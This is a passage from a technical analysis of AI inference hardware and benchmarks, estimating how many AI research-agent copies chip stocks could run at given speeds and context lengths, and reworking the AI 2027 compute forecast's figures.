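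With this much bandwidth, reading the weights hardly slows an agent. Even if the twelve wafers read all 500 GB for every token, one wafer after another, the reading would take 24 microseconds. Cerebras gives a delay of 5 microseconds for data leaving a WSE-3, so twelve transfers would add 60. At 84 microseconds per token, an agent could in theory receive about 12,000 tokens a second, far more than Cerebras reports for any large model. Most of the time per token must therefore go to other things, probably including delays between cores on the wafer.

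The next system, the CS-4, supports this reading. Cerebras (2026) says the CS-4 has 43,200 TB/s of bandwidth per wafer, twice that of the CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3, and is up to twice as fast. SemiAnalysis attributes the speedup mainly to bandwidth. But the CS-4 gets the extra bandwidth by running the same wafer at twice the clock speed, which also speeds up arithmetic and shortens many of the delays. Its memory capacity is still 44 GB per wafer, so it can hold no more contexts than before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), logic and memory already cover the whole wafer, and Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory chips on top of it in the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4.

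### Outside tests and makers' claims

The most independent tests come from Golden and colleagues at Harvard and Meta, who measured eight kinds of accelerator. With a small batch and Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on one wafer, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as an H100, and Groq's service took 30% as long. These speed-ups of 4.4 and 3.3 times are much smaller than the chips' bandwidth advantages over the H100.

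For larger models, Golden and colleagues had to rely on calculations. With Llama 3.1 70B and contexts of 128,000 tokens, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use in small batches, but the H100 and several other chips did better as batches grew. Groq's first chip was among the best at decoding only if the calculation ignored communication between chips. Serving such a model can take from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on their memory, and communication delays across hundreds of chips cancelled Groq's advantage.

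The only outside test of NVIDIA's new Groq system is less independent, because it used a system that NVIDIA had set up in its own data centre. Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, and almost the same speed with 10,000. A rack of these chips has about 40,000 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). Even at 16 bits, reading Gemma's weights at that rate would take less than 1% of the 0.29 milliseconds per token, so delays matter more than bandwidth here too.

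ServeTheHome also reports that a rack running this model can decode 11,000 tokens a second. If that is the total for all users, the rack could serve only about three agents at the measured speed.

| System and model | Speed for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| CS-3, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 times an H100 | Golden and colleagues |
| Groq's service, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 times an H100 | Golden and colleagues |
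| Groq 3 LPX rack, Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 tokens/s | Artificial Analysis, on NVIDIA's own system |
| CS-4, GPT-OSS-120B | Over 4,400 tokens/s, "up to 30 times" GPU systems | Cerebras |
| CS-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 tokens/s, up to 14 times the standard service | OpenAI |

The makers' speedup ratios depend on the baseline they choose. OpenAI's factor of 14 implies that its standard service delivers about 54 tokens a second, a speed that suits large batches. Ordinary chips can serve a single user much faster, as TileRT showed by reaching 500 tokens a second with GLM-5. The two speeds are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

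Golden and colleagues found that the CS-3 draws its full rated power while decoding and 80% of it while idle. NVIDIA's chips draw 50% to 60% of their rated power while decoding and 20% while idle. The CS-3 has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s. A system with room for only a few agents might not stay that busy if those agents spend much of their time waiting for tools.

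Published prices are mainly for small models. Artificial Analysis' *Groq* lists six models on Groq's own service, with average prices from $0.05 to about $0.20 per million tokens. SRAM chips can evidently serve such models cheaply, but the largest has 120 billion parameters, and a model several times that size would occupy several times as many chips.

### Frontier models and hybrid systems

OpenAI first used Cerebras hardware in production in February 2026, for a small coding model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* reports a claimed speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that selected customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, at up to 750 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) says the model has the same weights and precision as on OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI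 ties wider access to growth in capacity, so this is not yet a way to run large numbers of agents.

NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, as CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reports, and hired most of Groq's engineers. The resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips with 0.5 GB of SRAM each, or 128 GB in total. K2.6 would fill four such racks. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production and that Nebius would be the first cloud provider to adopt it.

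NVIDIA therefore sells the LPX as a companion to its Rubin racks and describes three ways to combine them:

- The Rubin chips do the prefill and send the finished cache to the LPX, which does all the decoding.
- The Rubin chips hold the caches and compute attention, while the LPX holds the remaining layers, which contain most of the weights. The racks exchange data at every layer with full attention.
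- The LPX runs a small draft model for speculative decoding, and the Rubin chips check its tokens.

The second arrangement solves much of the capacity problem, because the caches stay in HBM. A Rubin rack with 72 chips has about 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for the caches of 4,600 agents running K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of context. But keeping the weights in fast SRAM does not remove the trade-off between speed and copies, because the rack still has to read an agent's cache from HBM for every token that agent writes. The rack's published bandwidth of about 1,600 TB/s limits it to at most 350,000 tokens a second in total. If all 4,600 agents wrote at once, each would get no more than 77 tokens a second. At 700 tokens a second per agent, the rack could serve about 500 agents.

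NVIDIA's own projections show a similar trade-off. ServeTheHome describes curves in which adding LPX racks delivers each user's tokens up to five times as fast but lowers the efficiency of total throughput. By contrast, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim of 35 times the throughput per megawatt. Both can be true if the 35-fold figure applies to very high serial speeds, at which Rubin chips alone produce few tokens. We could then infer little from it about a population of agents working at ordinary speeds.

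Cerebras also promotes the CS-4 for use alongside other accelerators. Analysts quoted in Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* expect its standard Ethernet connections to make this easier, but warn that operators may have to manage the CS-4 with separate software.

### When speed is worth fewer copies

Faster decoding shortens only the part of a task that the agent spends writing. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole task:

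speed-up of the task = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent writing + share of time spent writing ÷ speed-up of writing)

Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast on its wafers as on OpenAI's standard service. It answered difficult exam questions, which need little besides reasoning, 6.9 times as fast. If the model wrote 14 times as fast, the advertised maximum, the formula implies that writing took up about 88% of its time on the tasks and 92% on the exam questions when it ran on the standard service. These shares would be higher if the average gain in writing speed was below that maximum.

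Research agents may spend much less of their time writing. Suppose an agent writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and code in each step, then waits for a tool or an experiment before starting the next step. The table compares speeds of 50 and 700 tokens a second.

| Wait in each step | Step at 50 tokens/s | Step at 700 tokens/s | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 43 s | 14 |
| 2 minutes of tests | 12 min | 2 min 43 s | 4.4 |
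| 1-hour experiment | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 43 s | 1.15 |
| 10-hour experiment | 10 h 10 min | 10 h 43 s | 1.02 |

A project with 50 dependent steps and two minutes of tests in each would take 2.3 hours instead of 10. Extra copies could not shorten such a project, so an operator who needs its result soon should accept running far fewer copies. If each step instead needed a one-hour experiment, the project's duration would fall only from 58 hours to 51.

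When there are many independent projects, the speed-up is also the number of slow copies that one fast copy can replace. A fast agent that runs two minutes of tests in each step replaces 4.4 slow ones, so fast hardware does more total work only if it can run more than about 23% as many agents as slow hardware. This would be hard to achieve with wafers. By Golden and colleagues' peak-power ratios, a WSE-3 uses about as much power as 34 H100s, which together hold 62 times as much memory. A wafer therefore has room for few agents with long contexts, and its memory is too scarce to leave occupied while an agent waits.

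Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) argues that fast chips are mainly for people who are waiting for an answer. If an agent works overnight without supervision, a delay does no harm, and cheap, plentiful memory is more useful than speed. This holds for large numbers of separate tasks, but less well for research in which each result determines the next question, because each slow step delays the ones that depend on it.

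OpenAI's staff already use the fast service for research. They often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and OpenAI expects the faster model to allow several rounds in one working day. The announcement gives no measurements, and a faster model does not shorten the experiments. Several rounds a day are possible only if each experiment takes an hour or two, or if the work between experiments caused most of the delay.

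## Measured numbers of agents per chip, rack and megawatt

The agent counts so far come from published chip speeds, corrected in places for how real systems perform. In 2026, two benchmarks, AgentPerf from Artificial Analysis and AgentX from SemiAnalysis, tested capacity more directly by replaying recorded agent sessions on real hardware. Epoch AI instead built an index that predicts how much agent work each kind of chip can handle, so it could compare whole chip stocks.

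### AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis recorded three open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5) as they fixed issues in public code repositories. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, each simulated agent works through these recorded sessions by sending a request, waiting for the reply, pausing instead of running a tool, and then sending the next request. Each pause has a fixed length of up to 5 seconds, drawn from the durations of real tool calls.

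Contexts grow to as many as 131,000 tokens, and the server may use prefix caching. The median reply is about 150 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*. Each measurement keeps the number of agents constant for at least ten minutes. Artificial Analysis gives companies 500 sessions for tuning their systems and keeps the full test set private.

The first version of the benchmark measured the highest number of agents that a system could serve while meeting requirements for writing speed and for the wait before the first token of a reply. NVIDIA lists three levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

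| Level | Speed that three-quarters of requests must reach | Wait for the first token that 95% of requests must not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 tokens/s | 10 s |
| 2 | 100 tokens/s | 5 s |
| 3 | 300 tokens/s | 3 s |

NVIDIA announced that its GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 server. The company's posts are inconsistent about the speed at which this figure applies. The announcement mentions 20 and 60 tokens a second, neither of which is among the three levels, while an AI-generated summary in the technical post links the 20-fold figure to a speed of 300 tokens a second. The technical post gives counts only for 30 tokens a second, and these imply a factor of 24. The table also includes figures calculated from these counts.

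| At 30 tokens/s per agent | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |
| Agents per system (8 or 72 chips) | 11 | 4,140 | 370 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 | 24 |
| Implied power per chip | 540 W | 940 W | 1.7 |

The ratio per chip is higher than the ratio per megawatt because each GB300 draws more power. Artificial Analysis measures only the power of the processor and its HBM. A data centre also has to power host processors, network switches and cooling, so a data centre that draws one megawatt in total would run fewer than 61,400 agents. The count includes agents waiting for a simulated tool.

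NVIDIA has an incentive to report a large gain over its older product, and its posts do not describe how much work went into tuning the H200 system. The workload also differs from long research projects. Requests average 27,000 tokens, and no agent waits more than five seconds for a tool, so the test is weak evidence about copies that hold long histories in memory while an experiment runs.

Artificial Analysis has since stopped using the number of agents as its main result. It now plots a system's total throughput against the speed each agent receives, and divides the throughput by power, number of chips or rental price. The main chart uses a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

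Total throughput includes input tokens that the server reads from the cache. When the average request is 27,000 tokens and the reply is a few hundred, about 99% of the counted tokens are input. An agent that completes one such turn every ten seconds adds about 2,700 tokens a second to the total. A system with a throughput of one million tokens a second would therefore serve about 370 of these agents, far fewer than if all the counted tokens were output.

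Another benchmark for agents, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, appeared in November 2026, and NVIDIA claims the lead for its Vera Rubin rack.

### AgentX

AgentX comes closer to the long contexts of research work. Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they replayed the sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the requests had more than 88,000 input tokens and a tenth had more than 272,000.

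The replay keeps the length of each request and reply, the pauses between turns, the subagent launches and the amount of text that requests share. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the text is synthetic to protect users' privacy. The server has to write exactly as many tokens as the original model did. A unique marker at the start of every session prevents one session from using another's cache. The benchmark shortens pauses only when all sessions are idle at once.

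The operator sets the load by choosing how many sessions run at the same time. A session with subagents may send several requests at once. AgentX reports throughput, speed and waiting time at each load, but not a maximum number of agents.

Two of the runs still give a rough idea of agents per chip. An eight-chip B300 system ran 48 sessions per chip, and an eight-chip B200 system ran about 25. Both systems had enough HBM for about 112,000 tokens of cache per session, four times the average context in AgentPerf. SemiAnalysis used these loads to show how the caches behaved, so the session counts are not the most the systems could serve at a given speed.

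The ranking of chips changed with the model and the software.

| Model | Result as of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB200 and GB300 racks were NVIDIA's most competitive systems. The H200 kept up with some newer chips per dollar, but only with few sessions. |
| Kimi K3 | AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack per dollar where requests took 40 to 60 seconds. |
| MiniMax M3 | B200 and B300 servers beat the GB200 and GB300 racks per dollar. |
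| Qwen3.5 397B | The B300, using 4-bit numbers, delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. |
| GLM-5.3 | With SGLang, NVIDIA's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's at 150 tokens a second. With AMD's own ATOM program, AMD beat the GB300 rack over part of the range. |

The MiniMax result is surprising because the GB200 rack in InferenceX v2 produced almost three times as many tokens per chip as ordinary B200 servers. Quilici and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the program that assigns requests to chips tracks every live context, and as contexts grow in number and length, this work slows down the whole rack. Second, SemiAnalysis had no well-tuned software for spreading this model's experts or contexts across many chips. A rack costs more per chip, so each token costs more if the software uses the rack's fast links poorly.

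A shortage of memory can cause software problems, as it did with Kimi K3. The model does not fit on one B200 server in practice, so operators had to split its layers between servers. Until shortly before the article appeared, vLLM could not combine this split with speculative decoding, so the B200 fell well behind the MI355X, which has 1.5 times as much memory.

### How much software changed the results

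Developers using AgentX made some improvements as large as the difference between two generations of chips. SGLang used to prioritise new input over agents that were already writing, which left many chips idle under heavy load. When developers forced it to alternate between the two, output throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

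A person at a keyboard would find a 59-second wait unacceptable, and Quilici and colleagues expect most services to keep 90% of waits below 5 seconds. But they note that very long-running agents can use the settings with the highest throughput, because waiting time matters little for such agents. The same chips could therefore run more unattended research copies than the figures for interactive services suggest.

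Other improvements came from reducing overhead outside the model's arithmetic. SGLang had been preparing new chip code for almost every context length. Reusing the same code for all lengths raised output by about 27% with 384 sessions. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, had been converting the whole history from text to tokens again on every turn. Converting only the changed part reduced the average time from 185 to 11 milliseconds. For MiniMax M3, the slowest 1% of cache transfers between prefill and decode chips took almost 27 seconds with only five sessions, because the system split each cache into thousands of small pieces. Combining the pieces reduced this to an eighth of a second.

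Long contexts also slow down other agents in the same batch. On the GB300, Quilici and colleagues found that a decoding step with mixed context lengths took 9.8 milliseconds longer than a matching one. Attention caused 8.4 milliseconds of the difference, because agents with short contexts had to wait for those with the longest. Calculations that use only the average context length, including the earlier ones for the GB200 rack, do not include this delay.

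A benchmark that measures only throughput can also give a good score to a system that makes errors. For example, one fault in SGLang put parts of a reused cache in the wrong positions. In a test that hid facts in a text of 127,500 tokens, the model found 2 of 128 before developers fixed the fault and all 128 afterward. SemiAnalysis checks the accuracy of every configuration it publishes, but it uses synthetic text, so it can't tell whether an agent would have completed its task.

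All 393 sessions come from one company and one coding tool, so other research agents may have different pauses and context lengths. The results also go out of date quickly. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when new optimisations in vLLM put the B200 ahead, three days before SemiAnalysis published the article. By November, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reported that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs were competing closely with the GB300 on cost per token and sometimes beating it.

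### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Replaying sessions with every AI model on every kind of chip would take too long for an estimate of the world's chip stock. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, Epoch AI, 9 November 2026) instead uses a hardware model to compare chips, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

The index estimates how many requests with 262,000 cached tokens a chip can serve at once, and accounts for whether the chip can compute with shorter numbers. By this measure, one GB300 is worth eight H200s. The next generation, the VR200 in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, is worth 2.2 GB300s, or about 18 H200s.

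Epoch AI then applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold and capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, which implies that the average chip's capacity for agents, relative to its arithmetic speed, rose by about 77%. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity, based on uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies had received.

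The main reason for the gap is NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026, these chips made up half of the world's 8-bit arithmetic capacity but 73% of its capacity for agents, so they had 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic as the other chips. The B300 and GB300 accounted for 47 of those 73 percentage points. Google's TPU v7 provided another 14% of the world's agent capacity, and all remaining AI chips, including every H100 and H200, provided about 13%.

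Agent capacity grew 4.6 times over the year, so chips sold during the year provided 78% of agent capacity at the end of it, compared with 62% of arithmetic capacity. Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold in the same quarter a year earlier. If quarterly sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the total stock would fall towards 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI also expects a much smaller gain from the GB300 to the VR200 than from the H200 to the GB300.

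The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In practice, the GB300 reached only half of its predicted throughput in Epoch AI's test with Kimi K3. The index overstates the GB300's lead if older chips come closer to their predicted throughput, and understates it if they fall further short, as Quilici and colleagues found when they ran K3 on badly tuned Hopper chips.

The same stock would also have grown by a different factor for agents with short contexts, because a context of 262,000 tokens favours chips with plenty of memory. That is long even for AgentX, where only about a tenth of the requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro had contexts of that length.

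### Comparing the specifications with the measured agents

The H200 and GB300 appear in both AgentPerf and Epoch AI's index, so we can use them to test how well published specifications predict the number of agents. The GB300 figures below use the GB200's published 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth, and 50% more memory than the GB200.

| Per chip | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 1,980 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
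| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 141 | 280 | 2.0 |
| Link speed, one way (GB/s) | 450 | 900 | 2.0 |
| Capacity in Epoch AI's index | – | – | 8 |
| Agents in AgentPerf at 30 tokens/s | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |

No single specification comes close to either of the last two ratios, but memory capacity comes much closer once the model's weights are subtracted. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up 0.8 TB. An H200 server has 1.13 TB, which leaves 41 GB per chip for caches, while a GB300 rack has about 20 TB, which leaves almost 270 GB per chip. The rack therefore has 6.5 times as much cache space per chip, or about 8 times as much if 8% of memory is also set aside as working space. This is close to the index's factor of 8, although Epoch AI's calculation includes other limits.

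Cache space can't explain the factor of 41 in AgentPerf, because neither system was short of it. Even if each token of context took up 35 KB, as in Kimi K2.6, the H200 server's 11 agents would need only about 10 GB for their caches, out of the 330 GB available. The difference more likely comes from reading the weights, as a rough calculation with Epoch AI's corrections from the Kimi K2.5 tests shows:

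1. At 30 tokens a second, each decoding step can take 33.3 milliseconds. Fixed delays use 5 of these, which leaves 28.3 for reading memory.
2. At 30% of its published bandwidth, an H200 reads about 41 GB in that time and a GB300 about 68 GB.
3. Each H200 in the server holds 100 GB of weights, more than it can read in one step. Each GB300 in the rack holds only 11 GB.

The H200 server can therefore reach the required speed only with a batch so small that most experts stay unused. Each token uses 49 billion parameters, or about 25 GB of weights. If no two agents used the same experts, the eight H200s could read enough weights for about 13 agents per step, close to the 11 that NVIDIA reports. The match is partly coincidence, since agents share some weights and speculative decoding would reduce the number of steps. But the explanation holds as long as the H200 achieves less than about three-quarters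 of its published bandwidth.

The GB300 rack can read all its weights in less than 5 milliseconds, which leaves most of the step for reading caches. Each additional agent then adds only its own cache to the data the rack has to read.

The factor of 41 depends heavily on the required speed. At 10 tokens a second, each step could take 100 milliseconds, long enough for an H200 to read its 100 GB of weights and 37 GB of caches. A GB300 could read 217 GB of caches in the same time, about six times as much. Nobody has published a test at this speed, but for unattended copies that can work slowly, one GB300 may replace about 6 to 8 H200s, as long as the H200s' software can run such large batches.

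### What the specifications leave out

The GB300's memory bandwidth is 1.7 times that of the H200, so other differences must account for a factor of about 25 in AgentPerf. The links between chips probably contribute most. In InferenceX v2, linking 72 chips instead of 8 raised output per chip almost threefold for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as R1, so it gains more when each chip reads a smaller share of the weights.

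The effect of precision depends on how the H200 system stored the weights. If it used 8-bit numbers, as SemiAnalysis did for its H200 tests of the model, it had to read up to twice as much data as a GB300 using 4-bit numbers, and it would have needed at least two servers to hold the model. If both systems stored most weights in 4 bits, precision would mainly affect arithmetic. The GB300 can do arithmetic at least five times as fast as the H200 in 8-bit mode, but arithmetic speed was probably not the H200's main limit with so few agents.

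Factors of 1.7 for bandwidth, 3 for links and 2 for precision multiply to about 10. The remaining factor of 4 would then come from software and from the extra benefit of spreading a larger model over more chips. These factors interact, and no published test varies them one at a time, so other splits are possible. NVIDIA credits the 72-chip domain, software that spreads experts across it, and 4-bit and 8-bit code that computes while data travels between chips.

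The GB300 could also have run more agents. After reading the weights, each chip has time to read about 57 GB of caches per step. DeepSeek V4 needs about a tenth of V3.2's cache memory at a million tokens. If the same saving applied at 27,000 tokens, each agent's cache would be roughly 0.1 GB, and bandwidth would support about 600 agents per chip, ten times the measured number. Something other than bandwidth must have limited the rack, perhaps bursts of new input, the ten-second limit on the first token, or the software that manages thousands of sessions.

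Comparisons between chips of the same generation also depend heavily on software. In AgentX, the B300's extra memory gave it almost twice the B200's cache space, yet the two performed about equally per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro with vLLM. The MI355X has the same memory advantage over the B200, but on the same model it went from matching the B200 to trailing it when a software update made the B200 faster.

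## From a chip stock to a number of copies

The number of agents per chip isn't enough for a forecast, because companies also use their chips to serve customers, train models and run experiments. The full conversion multiplies three numbers:

copies = chips in operation × share of chips running research agents × agents per chip

Agents per chip depends on the model, the length of the contexts and the speed each agent receives. Where memory bandwidth is the limit, the steps of the earlier rack calculation combine into one formula:

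agents per rack = (efficiency × memory bandwidth × (1 ÷ tokens per second − fixed delay) − bytes of weights) ÷ bytes of one cache

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, for example, used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A GB200 rack counts as about 182 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, so OpenAI would have had about 9,600 racks if it had only GB200s. About half of its computing power that year went to research and training and half to serving models, but we can't tell from this split how much ran research agents.

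*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, expects a leading company to use 6% of its computing power to run AI researcher copies in 2027. That share of OpenAI's chip stock would be 575 racks. Using the earlier count of 800 copies per rack, for Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts and 35 tokens a second, those racks could run about 460,000 copies. The table changes one input at a time.

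| Input changed | New value | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 460,000 |
| Chip stock | 1.25 or 2.19 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's 90% range) | 330,000 or 580,000 |
| Share for research agents | 3% or 12% | 230,000 or 920,000 |
| Speed per agent | 17.5 or 100 tokens/s | 1.1 million or 47,000 |
| Context length | 32,000 or 256,000 tokens | 1.8 million or 230,000 |
| Bandwidth efficiency | 90% instead of 30% | 1.5 million |
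| Time spent decoding | 50% instead of 100% | 920,000 |
| Model | Kimi K3 | 980,000 |

The number of copies changes in proportion to the stock and the share, but it falls faster than the speed rises. At 100 tokens a second, each step lasts 10 milliseconds. Fixed delays take 5 of these and reading the weights takes almost 3, which leaves about 2 milliseconds for reading the caches, compared with 21 at 35 tokens a second. Raising the speed from 35 to 100 tokens a second therefore cuts the number of copies about tenfold.

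Measured results can replace the formula where they exist. AgentPerf measured 4,140 agents per GB300 rack, which would give 2.4 million copies on 575 racks. However, that result is for a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with contexts averaging only 27,000 tokens.

The share is the least certain input. Dean assumes it rises from 1% in 2024 to 6% in 2027, while research experiments grow from 4% of the company's computing power to 35%. Dean thinks running more agents would leave too few chips to test their ideas. A company whose agents needed fewer experiments could run many more copies on the same stock.

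### The AI 2027 calculation

Dean measures the chip stock by arithmetic speed but counts agents by memory bandwidth. In the forecast, the leading company has 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, 6% of which is about 400,000. Dean then assumes that the company runs its research agents on 4,000 hypothetical inference chips of its own design. Each chip has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s and 17.8 TB of HBM. Together, the chips equal 400,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 800,000 in bandwidth.

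The second number is larger only because of the imagined chip, which has 7.2 TB/s of bandwidth for each H100-equivalent of arithmetic. The H100 has 3.35, the GB200 has 3.2, and Rubin has about 2.5 if its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed. If the company used GB200s instead, 400,000 H100-equivalents would have the bandwidth of about 350,000 H100s by Dean's measure, which counts an H100 as 3.6 TB/s.

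Dean's forecast of the total stock has been more accurate. It was 18 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then.

To find how many copies the chips can run, Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 of them. The model is the equivalent of a 10-trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter for each token. For the largest number of copies, every chip holds its own copy of the model:

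1. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB. Dean reserves another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches.
2. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, 440 caches fit on each chip, or 440,000 on all 1,000.
3. Each step reads 5 TB of weights and 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB/s, this takes 22 milliseconds, so each agent receives 45 tokens a second.

For the highest speed, ten chips share one copy of the model and serve only ten agents:

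1. The 1,000 chips form 100 groups, which serve 1,000 agents in total.
2. Each step reads about 5.3 TB, nearly all of it weights.
3. Ten chips together read 7,200 TB a second, so each agent receives about 1,350 tokens a second.

Dean places the deployment for early 2027 between these extremes, at 300,000 copies and 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. As the middle column shows, dividing the chips into groups of four, with each group serving 300 agents, would produce exactly these figures.

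| | Most copies | Early 2027 | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per copy of the model | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Agents per copy of the model | 440 | 300 | 10 |
| Data read per step | 16 TB | 12.5 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second for each agent | 45 | 230 | 1,350 |
| Agents on 4,000 chips | 1,760,000 | 300,000 | 4,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 79 million | 69 million | 5.4 million |

Switching from the arrangement with the most copies to the middle one makes each agent five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13%. Going from there to the highest speed cuts total output by more than 90%, because only ten agents then share each reading of the weights.

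### Checking the size of the caches

The count of 440 agents per chip depends on a factor that Dean's main text leaves out. The model has 250 layers, and each layer represents a token as 50,000 numbers. With one key and one value of that length per layer, at half a byte per number, the cache takes up 12.5 MB per token:

2 × 50,000 × 250 × 0.5 bytes = 12.5 MB

A context of 20,000 tokens would then need a 250 GB cache, and only 44 such caches would fit into 11 TB. The missing factor is in a footnote, which multiplies the cache by 0.1 for grouped-query attention and so reduces it to 25 GB per agent. A tenfold saving is reasonable, since it lies between the savings from grouped-query and latent attention in the earlier comparison for K2.6.

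Other assumptions matter as much. Dean describes the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB each, but that adds up to 8.6 TB, not 17.8 TB. Converting a mixture-of-experts model into an equivalent model that uses every parameter also understates the memory its weights need. Dean treats a model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, as equivalent to one with 10 trillion. That may be a fair estimate of the compute needed to run it, but its weights would fill 10 TB of memory, not the 5 TB that the 10-trillion-parameter equivalent would need.

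| Assumption changed | Agents that fit on one chip |
|---|---|
| None | 440 |
| No grouped-query attention | 44 |
| 128,000-token contexts instead of 20,000 | 69 |
| 8.6 TB of memory instead of 17.8 TB | 74 |
| Mixture-of-experts model with 20 trillion parameters | 240 |

The context length assumption looks the most outdated. In the coding sessions behind AgentX, the median request had 142,000 input tokens, seven times Dean's average.

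Dean's speeds are also optimistic, because the calculation assumes that chips reach their full published bandwidth and never wait for one another. Dean says the curves do not fully account for communication between chips but doubts that including it would change them much. At 230 tokens a second, however, a step lasts only 4.3 milliseconds, which is less than the 5-millisecond fixed delay that Epoch AI fitted to current systems. Dean's model also has four times as many layers as K2.6, so its chips would have to exchange data more often. Purpose-built chips could shorten the delays, since each would do the work of many current chips.

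With Epoch AI's corrections for bandwidth and delay, the four-chip groups could serve about 615,000 agents at 35 tokens a second if contexts averaged 20,000 tokens, and about 96,000 if contexts averaged 128,000 tokens. These corrections may not suit a chip that nobody has built, but the longer contexts alone reduce the count by more than a factor of six.

The forecast also gives two different totals for the end of 2027. Its summary predicts about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, while its table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. At Dean's ratio of tokens to thinking speed for early 2027, 430 tokens a second is about 37 times human speed. The table is closer to what the assumed chips could deliver. In the forecast, the model has by then shrunk to 2 trillion parameters and the company has 10,000 chips. If each cache still used 25 GB, groups of ten chips could serve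 600,000 agents at 450 tokens a second, or a million at about 280. A smaller model might also have smaller caches, which would narrow the gap.

### Counts from training compute, prices and tokens

Earlier forecasters often avoided the details of inference hardware. The writer Holden Karnofsky reasoned from the computing power used for training, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reasoned from token prices.

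The training method compares the arithmetic needed for training and inference. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the finished model takes about two. If a developer switches the training chips to inference and uses their arithmetic units equally well, the chips can process three tokens in the time that training took for one. The number of parameters cancels out, so a forecaster does not need to know it. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then process 5.2 million tokens a second, enough to run about 150,000 agents at 35 tokens a second each.

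*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, collects several claims about how many copies of an AI model could run at once. One is that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each writing 10 words a second. Another comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who expected the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run "millions of instances of it".

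A training-based count assumes that inference uses the chips as efficiently as training does, and this is its weak point. For K2.6 agents with long contexts, the count based on arithmetic for the active weights gave 400 times as many copies as the corrected count based on bandwidth, and a training-based count can be too high by a similar factor.

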